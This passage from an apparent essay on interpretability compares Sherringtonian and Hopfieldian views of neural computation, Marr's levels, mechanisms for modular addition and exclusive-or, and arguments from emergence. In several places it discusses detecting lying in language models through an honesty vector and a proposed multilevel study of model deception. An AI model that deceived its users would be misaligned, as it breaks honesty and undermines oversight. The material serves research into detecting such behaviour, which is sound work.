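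Some of these neurons responded to one thing only, such as the type of task. Others had mixed selectivity, which means that their response depended on a combination, such as a certain picture in a certain task. Rigotti and others, in the 2013 study that Barack and Krakauer describe, trained decoders to identify the task and the pictures from the activity. The decoders did better than chance with either kind of neuron. The researchers then estimated the dimensionality of the population's activity, which is the number of independent ways in which it can vary. They counted how many two-way groupings of the task conditions a decoder could learn to a set accuracy, and converted the count $N_c$ into a number of dimensions:

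$$d = \log_2 N_c$$

The dimensionality was lower when the monkey made a mistake than when it answered correctly, across a range of population sizes. The difference disappeared when the researchers left out non-linear mixed selectivity, in which a neuron's response to a combination is not the sum of its responses to the parts. Barack and Krakauer conclude that the errors partly reflect a loss of capacity to represent things, and that this loss is a property of the population, not of any single neuron.

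The study shows that fewer dimensions and more errors go together, but not that losing dimensions caused the errors, since distraction might cause both in a monkey. In a language model, researchers can test for causation by changing the representation and observing what the model does, as they do when steering with the honesty vector.

### Objections and replies

One objection to the Sherringtonian view concerns tasks that require "exclusive or", such as responding to a picture that contains a cat or a dog but not to one that contains both. Perceptrons, simple artificial neurons from the 1950s, could not do this, and some neuroscientists think explanations in terms of single neurons fail for the same reason.

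Barack and Krakauer disagree. Let neuron A, for cats, and neuron B, for dogs, both connect to neuron C, with weights of −1 and +1. C fires if its total input is more than 0.5 above or below zero. With a cat alone the total is −1, and with a dog alone it is +1, so C fires. With both, the inputs cancel and C stays silent. Researchers have even observed single cells that compute "exclusive or" in slices of human cortex. The trouble is that every such problem would need its own dedicated circuit, and the brain would soon run out of room. Mixed selectivity is more economical. Let $x_1$ be 1 if there is a cat and $x_2$ be 1 if there is a dog, and 0 otherwise. If another neuron responds only to the combination, so that its activity is $x_1x_2$, then

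$$x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$$

is 1 for exactly one animal and 0 otherwise. Because of the extra dimension, a simple weighted sum can now give the answer, and other weighted sums of the same three neurons can solve other problems.

Another objection to the Sherringtonian view is that the brain often encodes information in whole populations of neurons. Sherringtonians can accept this as long as each neuron has a definite role in a circuit that produces the population's activity. Barack and Krakauer think population effects count against the Sherringtonian view only if attempts to explain those effects through local circuits fail.

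Their own objection is about meaning. If only single nodes carry content, a wave that means "help" and a wave that means "hello" need separate circuits, even though the movement is the same. The thought that snow is white would need either its own node or separate nodes for "snow", "white" and the relation between them, in which case nothing in the system would carry the meaning of the whole thought.

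The Hopfieldian view has trouble accounting for single neurons that seem to have clear functions. Grid cells, for example, fire when an animal is at regularly spaced points in its surroundings, and seem to provide a map. Barack and Krakauer reply that population-level learning may shape these cells. Artificial networks that learn to keep track of their position have developed similar cells, apparently as part of an efficient solution learned by the whole population.

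The brain's many specialised pathways between areas are hard for the Hopfieldian view to explain, because it treats connections as secondary. Hopfieldians can answer that the wiring explains a population's dynamics, and the dynamics explain the behaviour. They can also accept that populations must be connected without specifying every link between neurons.

Each side's main reply is to move the other side's evidence to the second level, so the dispute is hard to settle with any single discovery about the brain. Barack and Krakauer favour the Hopfieldian view partly because it is more general. They argue that any system that computes from neuron to neuron can also be described as moving through a neural space, while the reverse isn't always possible. This seems to be the weakest part of their case, because a pocket calculator also moves through a space of electrical states, but that description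 wouldn't explain how it adds.

### Attempts to reconcile the views

Barack and Krakauer suggest that one view might replace the other, or that each might suit different parts of the brain, with Sherringtonian circuits in older structures such as the spinal cord and Hopfieldian computation in areas that take on new tasks. They also admit that the Hopfieldian view has gaps, since nobody has worked out exactly which operations the paths through a neural space correspond to, or how Hopfieldian populations interact with the Sherringtonian circuits of the senses and muscles.

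In August 2023, the Cognitive Computational Neuroscience conference (CCN) held a workshop on the dispute, with Barack and Krakauer among the eight organisers and speakers. *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations* (CCN, 2023) lists in its abstract what the Hopfieldian approach had yet to include: different types of cell, the selective responses of single neurons, and the circuits that give rise to representational spaces. The organisers left open whether the two views could merge, the Hopfieldian should absorb the Sherringtonian, or both should remain. The abstract describes the Sherringtonian view as being about the actions of single neurons, which is close to the version of that view that Barack and Krakauer had rejected.

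Most later work has tried to connect the two levels rather than choose between them. Two months before the workshop, Langdon, Genkin and Engel (2023) reviewed the evidence in terms of circuits and manifolds in *A unifying perspective on neural manifolds and circuits for cognition*. A manifold here is a low-dimensional surface or curve, within the much larger neural space, that the population's activity mostly stays close to. They point out that manifolds are often easy to interpret, but that the matching structure in the connections is difficult to find. Tatiana Engel also spoke at the workshop, and her laboratory tries to find this structure using what it calls latent circuits, as the neuroscience podcast Brain Inspired explains. Manoogian, Pal and colleagues (2026) present methods with the same aim in *Unifying neural population dynamics, manifold geometry, and circuit structure*.

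Whether manifolds explain anything is still disputed. According to *Model Predictive Control on the Neural Manifold* (2025), they may just be a convenient summary of neurons whose activity is correlated because they are connected, or they may reveal more fundamental dynamics. Only the second would make them first-level explainers. Their small number of dimensions may also be a product of the experiment. Neuroscientists usually infer it when a few principal components account for most of the variation, and rarely measure it rigorously, according to *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* (2026). In that paper, artificial networks that learned a standard set of cognitive tasks did keep to about two or three dimensions, but seemingly because the tasks were simple.

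A more ambitious proposal comes from Sharma, Goodman and Akarca (2026), in *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation*. They studied recurrent networks, whose hidden units feed back into each other at every time step, so a signal can pass through several connections before it reaches the output. If $W$ is the table of all the network's weights, each entry of $W^k$ adds up the signals that travel from one unit to another in exactly $k$ steps. Sharma and colleagues combined the possible lengths into one map:

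$$R = \sum_{k=2}^{L+1} (\alpha W^*)^k$$

Here $W^*$ is a rescaled copy of $W$, $L$ is the number of time steps and $\alpha$ (0.8 in the paper's plots) gives longer routes less weight. In one task, a network received 16 noisy inputs in four groups over five time steps and had to estimate the average of each group. The part of $R$ that links inputs to outputs correlated at 0.99 with the best possible solution, while the weights between hidden units correlated at 0.24. On a harder task that required multiplication, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.03.

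They suggest that the tension between the two views may disappear, because local connections add up to distributed patterns of routing. The result is useful, but the comparison favours their method. Hidden units have no natural order and don't correspond to particular inputs, so there was little reason to expect the weights between them to look like a map from inputs to outputs. The networks were also tiny. Even if the method worked on large models, it would show how connections produce a distributed pattern, and Hopfieldians already accept that they do. By Barack and Krakauer's definitions, it would not decide whether the connections or the pattern comes first in explaining behaviour.

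### What Zou and colleagues borrowed

Zou and colleagues present mechanistic interpretability as the Sherringtonian approach to AI. They write that the Sherringtonian view has explained simple mechanisms but struggled with complex phenomena, while the Hopfieldian view has shown more promise for higher-level cognition. They see no counterpart to the Hopfieldian view in machine learning and offer representation engineering as one. Their diagram of the two approaches keeps Barack and Krakauer's algorithmic and implementational levels but labels the Sherringtonian side "bottom-up" and the Hopfieldian side "top-down".

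These labels don't follow from the article. Barack and Krakauer disagree with Sherringtonians about what primarily explains cognition, and both views cover an algorithm and its implementation. Neither view determines where a researcher should begin. Researchers studying moving dots started with a high-level ability and broke it down into steps, which is top-down in one common sense. For the evidence about memory errors, researchers recorded many neurons and worked out the dimensionality from the recordings. Barack and Krakauer also recommend that Hopfieldians use neural data to discover computations, not just to fill in the details of existing theories, which sounds more like the data-first work that interpretability researchers call bottom-up.

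One phrase in the article supports Zou and colleagues. Barack and Krakauer write that the Hopfieldian view "starts at the level of representations and computations". But the sentence before it is about leaving biological details out of explanations, so they most likely mean where an explanation starts, not where research starts.

The view's claim about first-level explainers does carry over. It holds that properties of a model's activation space, not its components, directly explain behaviour such as lying. The honesty study gives this claim some support, since steering with the vector changed the answers. But Barack and Krakauer think researchers also have to identify the transformations that turn one representation into another, and finding a single honesty direction doesn't do that. It also isn't clear that the direction meets their standard for a representation, since the lie detector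 seemed to respond to lying as a topic as well as to actual lies.

*Understanding Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought from the Hopfieldian View* (2024) also tries to include movement. It treats chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, as movement between representation spaces. It finds these spaces by applying principal component analysis to the activations at selected layers, then uses them to locate errors in the reasoning. This is closer to Barack and Krakauer's programme, but it assumes that the directions of greatest variation are the most informative. In Zou and colleagues' benchmark experiments, the main direction sometimes picked up a superficial feature of the examples, which suggests caution about this assumption.

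The Hopfieldian view's record in neuroscience is also weak evidence about AI. Neuroscientists can record only some of a brain's neurons and usually don't know exactly how they connect, whereas interpretability researchers can read every weight and activation in a network whose weights they have. If the Sherringtonian approach has struggled with complex cognition partly because the wiring was hard to measure, that difficulty doesn't apply to GPT-2 small, though the number of connections might be just as serious a problem. Zou and colleagues also have evidence from artificial networks, including the finding that some networks keep working when researchers remove whole layers.

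### Where features fit

Circuit research that traces connections between sparse autoencoder features doesn't fit clearly into either approach. Zou and colleagues are inconsistent about features. Their introduction gives individual neurons and the connections between them as the basic units of mechanistic interpretability, but their review of earlier work describes circuits that connect "individual neurons or features". The distinction is still unclear in *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026), which treats sparse autoencoders as part of the bottom-up, Sherringtonian approach and describes them as working with neurons or *local* features. An autoencoder feature may well respond to one specific thing, but it isn't local in the sense that a neuron is.

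In Barack and Krakauer's terms, a circuit of such features is Sherringtonian at the algorithmic level, because it consists of nodes with specific content and weighted connections between them. It is Hopfieldian at the implementational level, because each node is a pattern of activity across a population. Their table doesn't include this combination, because they assume that Sherringtonian nodes correspond to particular neurons or areas.

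For Hopfieldians, neither specific neurons nor the specific connections between them are first-level explainers. In a transformer's residual stream, the individual numbers also have no fixed role, but specific connections do matter. Someone could rotate the whole stream, which changes every number in it, and adjust each component that reads from it or writes to it to match. Apart from some details of rescaling, the model would give the same outputs. But it would behave very differently if a head began to read from the wrong direction.

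Feature circuits also avoid some of the objections to the Sherringtonian view. Barack and Krakauer worried that a brain with one meaning per node would need an enormous number of circuits. This is less of a problem if superposition occurs in large models, because a network can then hold far more features than it has neurons. Their point about "snow is white" is harder to answer. Adding a feature for "snow" to a feature for "white" doesn't represent that the snow is what is white, so the network needs some way to link them. The name circuit has one way to track such relations, as its heads mostly pass on *where* a name first appeared instead of the name itself.

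Barack and Krakauer consider an intermediate position, in which the brain has a dictionary of basic functional types that either single neurons or populations can carry out. This is fairly close to a circuit of features. They conclude that such types could be second-level explainers at best, because explaining any cognitive ability requires combining several of them. But their own example suggests that first-level explainers can also need combining. Explaining the broken window takes both a fast ball and brittle glass, and they count both as first-level explainers.

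## Levels of analysis and what parts reveal about function

Barack and Krakauer compared the two views of the brain at two of David Marr's levels of analysis, the algorithmic and the implementational. Marr placed a third level, the computational, above them, and several groups of interpretability researchers have proposed organising their field around all three. If they are right, a study of a concept and a study of a circuit often answer different questions about the same network, and each should help answer the other's question.

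### Marr's three levels

In *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks*, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) explain the levels with a supermarket cash register. The computational level is what the system does, which for a register is addition. The algorithmic level is how it represents numbers and which steps it follows. A register could use decimal, binary or Roman numerals, and a decimal register would add the rightmost digits first and carry a one whenever a sum reached ten. The implementational level is the physical parts that carry out those steps, such as gears in an old register or a silicon chip in a phone.

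A cash register can add in binary or decimal, and either method can run on different hardware, so explaining it at one level doesn't settle the others. He et al. therefore want researchers to state the level of each claim. A computational claim about a language model might be that it completes sentences grammatically. An algorithmic claim might be that it finds the subject, works out whether the subject is singular or plural, and picks a verb to match. An implementational claim might be that certain neurons encode whether the subject is plural.

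He and colleagues admit that the boundaries between levels can move. Image-recognition networks rely heavily on texture, while people rely more on shape. One researcher could reasonably say that networks and people both recognise objects but use different algorithms. Another could reasonably say that the network's function is to recognise objects *by texture*, which makes the difference computational rather than algorithmic.

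### Proposals for interpretability

He et al. think that interpretability researchers have focused on the implementational level, done some work on algorithms, and neglected the computational level. Their main example is deception. At the computational level, researchers would define what counts as deception in a model, vary the prompts and training data, and build a theory that predicts when the model will deceive. At the algorithmic level, they would look for representational spaces that separate deceptive from honest behaviour, and check whether the same procedure produces different kinds of lie. At the implementational level, they would trace the circuits that keep track of the truth, the model's intention and the user's beliefs.

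The honesty study works mostly at the algorithmic level, which helps explain why its lie detector confused lying with talk about lying. A researcher who had first written down the difference between the two would have known to test whether the detector could tell them apart.

Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, divide the algorithmic level into semantic interpretation, which studies what properties a network represents, and algorithmic interpretation, which studies the operations it performs on those representations. They classify probes and sparse autoencoders as semantic and circuit discovery as algorithmic. This groups sparse autoencoders with the honesty vector, even though most researchers call them bottom-up. They also point out that Marr's levels are not useful for a trained network until someone has interpreted it. Before then, one can only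 call the activations the representations and the network's entire computation the algorithm, which is true but uninformative.

Vilas and colleagues use four levels. Marr and Tomaso Poggio had four in 1976, and later researchers dropped the one between the algorithm and the hardware. Vilas and colleagues bring it back as the level of primitives, the basic operations that a network acquires in training. Their worked example is factual recall:

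| Level | Factual recall |
|---|---|
| Computational | Given a subject and a relation, such as "France" and "capital", return the missing attribute, "Paris" |
| Algorithmic | Raise the scores of attributes that go with the subject, with the relation, and with the two together, then add up the scores and pick the highest |
| Primitives | A key-value memory: one list of numbers (the key) detects a pattern in the input, and its partner (the value) adds the information that goes with it |
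| Implementational | The particular MLP or attention layers that work as key-value memories |

A description like this yields predictions about the parts. If MLP layers store the facts in this way, some of their keys should respond strongly to the subject's tokens, and the matching values should raise the scores of the subject's attributes, which shouldn't happen in an untrained network. Vilas and colleagues also call for what philosophers of science call severe tests, which would probably rule out the proposed mechanism if it were absent. Many interpretability results from either approach lack an estimate of that probability.

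### How the levels constrain one another

Evidence at one level can rule out answers at another. The task narrows down the possible algorithms, and the hardware limits which of them can run. Vilas and colleagues give the example of a researcher who claims that a transformer can solve a class of problem that the architecture cannot solve, in which case facts about the parts would refute a claim about the function.

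Knowing the steps a task requires can also help explain what the parts of a system do. Neuroscientists long knew which brain circuits take part in processing speech, but understood what each contributed only after others had proposed the steps involved in recognizing speech. Vilas and colleagues suspect that research on factual recall has a similar gap. Hase and others found that locating a fact in the middle MLP layers of a GPT model does not mean that changing those layers will edit the fact as expected. Vilas and colleagues suggest that a step-by-step account of recall might have described the role of those layers more accurately.

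Krakauer told Jim Rutt in the podcast episode *EP 339 John Krakauer on Why Neuroscience Needs Behavior* that researchers should take the levels in order, first establishing the goal of a behaviour, then working out how the animal might achieve it, and only then looking for the neurons. For example, an animal could locate a sound using spatial or temporal cues, and a neuroscientist who has identified those two candidates can use recordings to decide between them. Krakauer thinks neuroscience has few good examples of researchers who worked in the other direction and recovered the algorithm from the tissue.

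One network learned to do modular addition with a wave-based method that researchers understood only in retrospect. Krakauer's proposal to study behavior before mechanisms may work better for animals, whose goals neuroscientists can often guess, than for networks that can find solutions nobody has thought of.

### Two networks that compute the same function

The two small networks below both compute exclusive-or on two inputs that are each 0 or 1. The output is 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. Each network has two hidden neurons, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and one output, $y$. ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0.

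Network A:
$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \quad y = h_1 - 2h_2$$

Network B:
$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad y = h_1 + h_2$$

| Inputs $(x_1, x_2)$ | Exclusive-or | Hidden state in A | Output of A | Hidden state in B | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 |
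| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (2, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

Network A counts how many inputs are 1 and applies a correction when both are. Network B measures how far each input exceeds the other. In Marr's terms, the two networks have the same computational description but differ at the algorithmic level.

Now suppose a researcher wants a concept vector for "exactly one input is 1". A simple recipe is to average the hidden states in which the concept is present, average those in which it is absent, and subtract. In network A this gives

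$$(1, 0) - (1, 0.5) = (0, -0.5)$$

and in network B it gives

$$(0.5, 0.5) - (0, 0) = (0.5, 0.5)$$

To read the concept, the researcher takes the dot product of each hidden state with the vector, as Zou and colleagues did for honesty. For the four rows of the table, the scores in B are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which separate the two classes perfectly. The scores in A are 0, 0, 0 and −0.5. The vector fails in A because the input (0, 0) gets the same score as the two inputs that have the concept. The two states without the concept, (0, 0) and (2, 1), lie on either side of (1, 0), so averaging them hides most of their difference from it.

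A still contains the information, since a linear probe on it with weights (1, −2) gives 0, 1, 1 and 0. Such a probe has to exist because the network uses those same weights to compute its output. Davies and Khakzar explain that this is one argument for linear probes, since a network that classifies things must make the classes linearly separable by its final layer. Earlier layers don't have to meet this requirement, and no linear probe can read exclusive-or from the raw inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$.

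Zou and colleagues used a version that takes the main direction of variation among paired differences, but it also fails in A. Pairing every example of the concept with every counterexample gives a direction of about (0.85, 0.53). The scores along it are 0, 0.85, 0.85 and 2.23, so they rise with the number of inputs that are 1. In B, the differences point equally along both axes, so there is no single main direction.

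Steering works with both vectors. Adding the failed vector (0, −0.5) to the hidden state of A raises the output by exactly 1, and adding (0.5, 0.5) does the same in B. A researcher who judged them only by steering would conclude that both had captured the concept. The failed vector in A can be used to control the output but not to read the concept. Zou and colleagues found the reverse with their utility direction.

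The mechanism also determines which other concepts a researcher can find. In A, $h_2$ is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so "both" is easy to read. In B, the hidden state is (0, 0) whether both inputs are 1 or neither is, so no method could recover "both" from it. The networks also differ on inputs outside the table. When both inputs are 0.5, A outputs 1 and B outputs 0. A researcher could predict this from the equations but not from the four original cases.

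A concept vector can therefore fail in one network and work in another, even when the two behave identically on every case tested, and the mechanism explains why. The example doesn't show how often this happens, because it uses two hidden dimensions and a concept chosen to be difficult. Zou and colleagues used vectors to read many concepts accurately in large models.

### One function, several mechanisms

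Different mechanisms can carry out the same function, which philosophers call multiple realizability. Krakauer thinks it is pervasive and refutes naive reductionism. He and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Prinz and others showing that small neural circuits with very different patterns of connection can perform the same function. One circuit can also perform different functions when the chemical signals around it change.

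Trained networks vary too. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong and colleagues trained small networks on modular addition and found at least two methods. Both place the numbers $a$ and $b$ on a circle at angles $ka$ and $kb$, for several values of $k$. In the "clock" method, the network multiplies the coordinates of the two points together, which adds their angles. The score of a candidate answer $c$ is then proportional to

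$$\cos(k(a + b - c))$$

and this is highest when $c$ is the right answer. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) sets out the steps of the "pizza" method. The network averages the two points, which gives a point in a direction halfway between them, and then its MLP layer doubles the angle. The score becomes

$$\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k(a - b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(k(a + b - c))$$

The extra factor is a weakness because when $a$ and $b$ lie on opposite sides of the circle, their average is the centre and every candidate scores 0. This is presumably part of why the network needs several values of $k$, since a pair that cancels out at one value may not cancel out at another. Zhong and colleagues found that networks switch sharply between the two methods as their width and attention strength vary, and that many run several imperfect copies of the pizza method at once.

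Whether these count as two mechanisms depends on the level of detail at which they are compared. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that neurons in both kinds of network respond to regularly spaced numbers. In one pizza network, for example, a neuron that responds strongly to a number also does so to the numbers four above and four below it. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of spaced-out candidates, and the groups together identify one. The paper describes this as an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after several divisions.

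Sun and Toneva prove that if researchers may pick any level of abstraction, then roughly speaking any two networks with the same outputs count as having the same mechanism, because someone can always construct a larger circuit that simplifies to both. Researchers comparing mechanisms therefore have to fix the level in advance.

A related problem is that several explanations can fit a *single* network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive-or, and checked every possible circuit inside it. They found 85 that computed the function perfectly on their own. The neurons of each circuit could be interpreted as logic gates in an average of 535.8 consistent ways, giving over 45,000 explanations in total. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for parts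 of the network that matched them. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

When Méloux and colleagues widened a network's hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to four tasks. The researchers acknowledge that toy networks may not be representative, but they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. These counts depend on a lenient standard, which a circuit meets if it gives the right answers on its own, whatever the rest of the network is doing. Many of the explanations may differ only in which neurons they include.

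*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) describes a milder case from Bayat Makou and others. They changed the input statistics but not the task, and found circuits that looked different but did the same computation. They call this phantom specialisation.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that having several explanations may not matter if each one predicts and controls the network's behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) goes further and argues against looking for one true way to divide up a network. Biologists rarely find a single correct level for a mechanism, and they use different models for different purposes. Accepting several explanations makes sense when they are at different levels, like the pizza method and the remainder theorem. It makes less sense when two accounts at the same level disagree about what a neuron does, because an experiment on that neuron might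 show that one of them is wrong.

### The microprocessor and the worm

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested neuroscience's methods on a system that engineers understand completely. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and treated three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as its behaviours. They knew how all 3,510 of its transistors were connected and could record the state of each one.

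Jonas and Kording began by removing transistors one at a time to see whether each of the three games would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 mattered for only some of the games. These transistors belong to general-purpose parts such as adders, so it would be misleading to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor" even if only that game needed it. The activity of some transistors also depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but the five they examined had no direct role in producing that brightness.

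Jonas and Kording also used a method closer to the top-down approach, so their criticism doesn't apply only to bottom-up research. They reduced the activity of all the transistors to six components and compared these with signals that engineers know to be important. Some components closely followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal for reading and writing memory. The transistors' combined activity therefore did carry meaningful variables, but finding them revealed little about how the chip processes information. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists a similar mistake in AI research, in which researchers report that a concept can be read from a network's activations as evidence that the network computes it.

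Engineers explain the chip in terms of registers, an arithmetic unit and a cycle of fetching and carrying out instructions, and barely mention single transistors. They can explain each unit in terms of smaller ones. The tests failed partly because the parts examined were too small and nobody had worked out the units in between. They also failed because a video game uses nearly everything on the chip at once. Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more from removing transistors if they could have made the processor repeat a single operation. Wang and colleagues had this advantage because they studied one narrow task in GPT-2 small.

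The roundworm *C. elegans* is a biological example of the same problem. Researchers have mapped all its neurons and the connections between them, but He and colleagues note that the map alone was not enough to explain the worm's behavior. One critic, quoted by Vilas and colleagues, said that larger mapping efforts in humans had "overpromised and underdelivered". Vilas and colleagues attribute this to the assumptions researchers must make when they choose what to map, and to the fact that neural parts rarely correspond one-to-one with cognitive functions.

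The worm is weaker evidence about AI than the microprocessor. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but Jonas and Kording point out that neuroscientists cannot yet also reconstruct how each connection transforms its input. An artificial network's weights include that information. Researchers also had complete information about the microprocessor, and they still learned little from these methods.

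### Comparisons with psychology

Some critics of bottom-up research would rather study AI as psychologists study people. AI Frontiers' opinion essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that few psychologists explain a person's behaviour by adding up what every neuron contributes. It also cites what the philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot put into words. For example, a driver usually can't say why they chose one parking space over the one beside it. If people cannot spell out their own decisions, the essay argues, expecting a step-by-step account of a large model's reasoning is ambitious.

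Tacit knowledge doesn't quite support this conclusion, because it concerns what people can report about themselves. An observer with complete access to the driver's brain might be able to explain what the driver can't. The stronger part of the argument is that there might be no short explanation to find. Krakauer similarly argues that anyone can draw and understand the circuit for the knee-jerk reflex, but that it is hard to imagine a diagram of neurons that would explain how someone understands the word "justice".

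The history of psychology also gives some support to looking inside models. Davies and Khakzar recall that behaviourists, who dominated academic psychology in the 1950s, tried to explain people entirely by stimulus and response. They could not account for language learning, problem-solving or working memory, and in the 1960s psychologists turned to mental representations and processes. Davies and Khakzar think that most research on deep learning still relies on the behaviourist assumption and is ready for a similar change. Psychologists made that change without tracing neurons, so this history supports studying representations more than it supports studying circuits.

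Behavioural experiments can settle questions that inspecting the parts would not. Krakauer describes an experiment on why people with Parkinson's disease move slowly. His group concluded that patients had normal motor control and implicitly preferred a slower pace, rather than slowing down to stay accurate. He considers language models "a new creature" for both psychology and neuroscience. Similarly, the finding that image networks favour texture over shape came from observing their behaviour, not from inspecting their weights.

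Sometimes behaviour and parts have to be studied together. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, think researchers should investigate complex AI systems as biologists investigate organisms, by breaking a capacity into smaller functions, assigning these to parts, and building the system back up to check the account. Their example is CLIP, a network that learned to match images with text. Researchers could make it classify an apple as a phone by sticking a label with the word "phone" on the apple. Kästner and Crook argue that ordinary reliability tests would not have predicted this, but that it made sense once researchers had found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and written words. Knowledge of parts might also help researchers anticipate similar failures.

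### Where the comparisons break down

Researchers who have a network's weights can read and alter any weight or activation, then run the same input again. He et al. point out that brains often respond differently to identical experiments, and that technical and ethical limits restrict what neuroscientists can do to them. Activation patching, which replaces the internal response to one input with the response to another, is routine in AI research but mostly impossible in a living brain. Psychologists infer mental processes from behaviour partly because they have little choice, a restriction that AI researchers with the weights do not face.

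The microprocessor was just as accessible, so access alone isn't enough. But Jonas and Kording chose to use only the standard methods of neuroscience. They recorded and removed transistors, but never ran a controlled pair of inputs and swapped one signal between the two runs. Wang and colleagues did this to separate the position of a name from the name itself. The microprocessor study is therefore a good reason to be cautious about recording and deleting parts, but weaker evidence about experiments that test what a part transmits.

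Some differences make networks harder to explain than brains. He and colleagues suggest that learning in the brain may act more locally and so produce more specialised regions, which would make functions easier to locate in a brain than in an artificial network. They also mention self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate for a researcher's change, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small did. Outsiders also have limited access to many commercial models, because the makers let them send text to the models but not inspect the activations.

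## The argument from emergence

Complete access to a network's weights would be of limited use if researchers couldn't understand its important behaviour by working upward from them. Zou and colleagues suspect this is so for high-level behaviour such as lying. Dan Hendrycks, one of that team, and his co-author Hiscott made a similar case in the AI Frontiers essay of May 2025 that compared the study of AI with psychology. Put together, their reasoning has four steps:

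1. Large neural networks are complex systems. They have huge numbers of components, with countless weak and nonlinear connections between them.
2. Complex systems have emergent properties, which the whole has and its parts, taken singly, lack.
3. Reducing a system to its parts therefore makes these properties hard to capture.
4. So researchers should start from higher-level properties, which in a neural network means its representations.

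Nobody in this debate seems to doubt that large networks are complex. Hendrycks and Hiscott support the rest of the argument with comparisons, for example that meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracing every molecule in the atmosphere. Meteorologists do, however, build up their forecasts from the physics of many small blocks of air, which are much larger than molecules and much smaller than storms. The comparison is a good reason to avoid starting too low, but a weaker reason to start at the top.

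### Weak and strong emergence

A whole can easily have a property that its parts lack. Network B in the previous section computes exclusive-or with two hidden neurons. Neither neuron's output is enough to determine whether exactly one input is 1, but the sum of the two outputs is. Exclusive-or is therefore emergent by Zou and colleagues' definition, and three short equations explain it completely.

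Philosophers and scientists often distinguish weak emergence from strong emergence. An interviewee on the website Why Are We Here says that in weak emergence, new powers appear that someone can still explain in terms of the lower level, while in strong emergence nobody can. He believes both exist. The view of the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, whose work Zou and colleagues cite, seems closer to weak emergence. In *Consciousness, reduction, and emergence* (2001), he suggests that self-awareness can presumably emerge once an organism is complex enough, without additional mechanisms or hidden causes.

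Strong emergence is hard to defend for an artificial neural network. The weights and the input determine the output (apart from any random choice among likely tokens), and every step in between is arithmetic that anyone with the weights can repeat. So nothing beyond the parts and their arrangement contributes to the behaviour. But someone could carry out every multiplication by hand and still have no idea why the model lied.

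Zou and colleagues mostly accept this, since they questioned whether deriving representations from neurons is useful, not whether it is possible. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they call it unlikely that circuits can fully explain neural networks "even in principle". The two statements are compatible if a circuit is a small subset of the network, since all the neurons together could determine something that no small subset does. The claim about circuits then depends on how much of a network a behaviour needs, and for this they rely on experiments that remove whole layers.

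### Anderson on building up and breaking down

People who make the emergence argument usually cite "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. Zou and colleagues summarise it as describing how complex phenomena can't simply be explained from the bottom up. Anderson's position is more specific. He accepts reductionism, the view that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, and says that nearly all working scientists do too. He rejects what he calls the constructionist hypothesis, the idea that someone who knows those laws could reconstruct the universe from them. The philosopher of science Morrison also reads him as acknowledging the importance of reduction while holding that emergence is necessary for understanding many physical phenomena.

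His main example is a series of molecules. In ammonia, a nitrogen atom sits at the tip of a pyramid with three hydrogen atoms at its base. The laws of quantum mechanics are the same whether the nitrogen is above or below the hydrogens, so a truly stationary state has to be an equal mixture of both arrangements. An ammonia molecule that starts out one way round flips about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape but is twice as heavy, and it flips at a tenth of the rate. Nobody had seen the still heavier phosphorus trifluoride flip at any measurable rate. Sugar molecules made by living things, which have about 40 atoms, all twist in the same direction and never flip.

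The laws are the same throughout, but a chemist describing sugar can no longer rely on their symmetry. Anderson calls this broken symmetry. He also doubts that anyone could predict ammonia's flipping from the fundamental laws without first using a higher-level concept, the lopsided pyramid, even though no stationary state has that shape. In very large systems, the changes can become mathematically sharp, as when a metal becomes superconducting and loses its electrical resistance. Physicists knew all the fundamental laws needed to explain superconductivity 30 years before they explained it.

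They did explain it, though, and Anderson thinks this kind of success matters. He argues that building the whole up from its parts is nearly impossible, but that analysing it into parts can be very fruitful. For example, he thinks the discoverer of the Josephson effect, a phenomenon in superconductors, would probably have missed it without understanding the broken symmetry behind superconductivity. He also credits the reduction of genetics to biochemistry with transforming biology.

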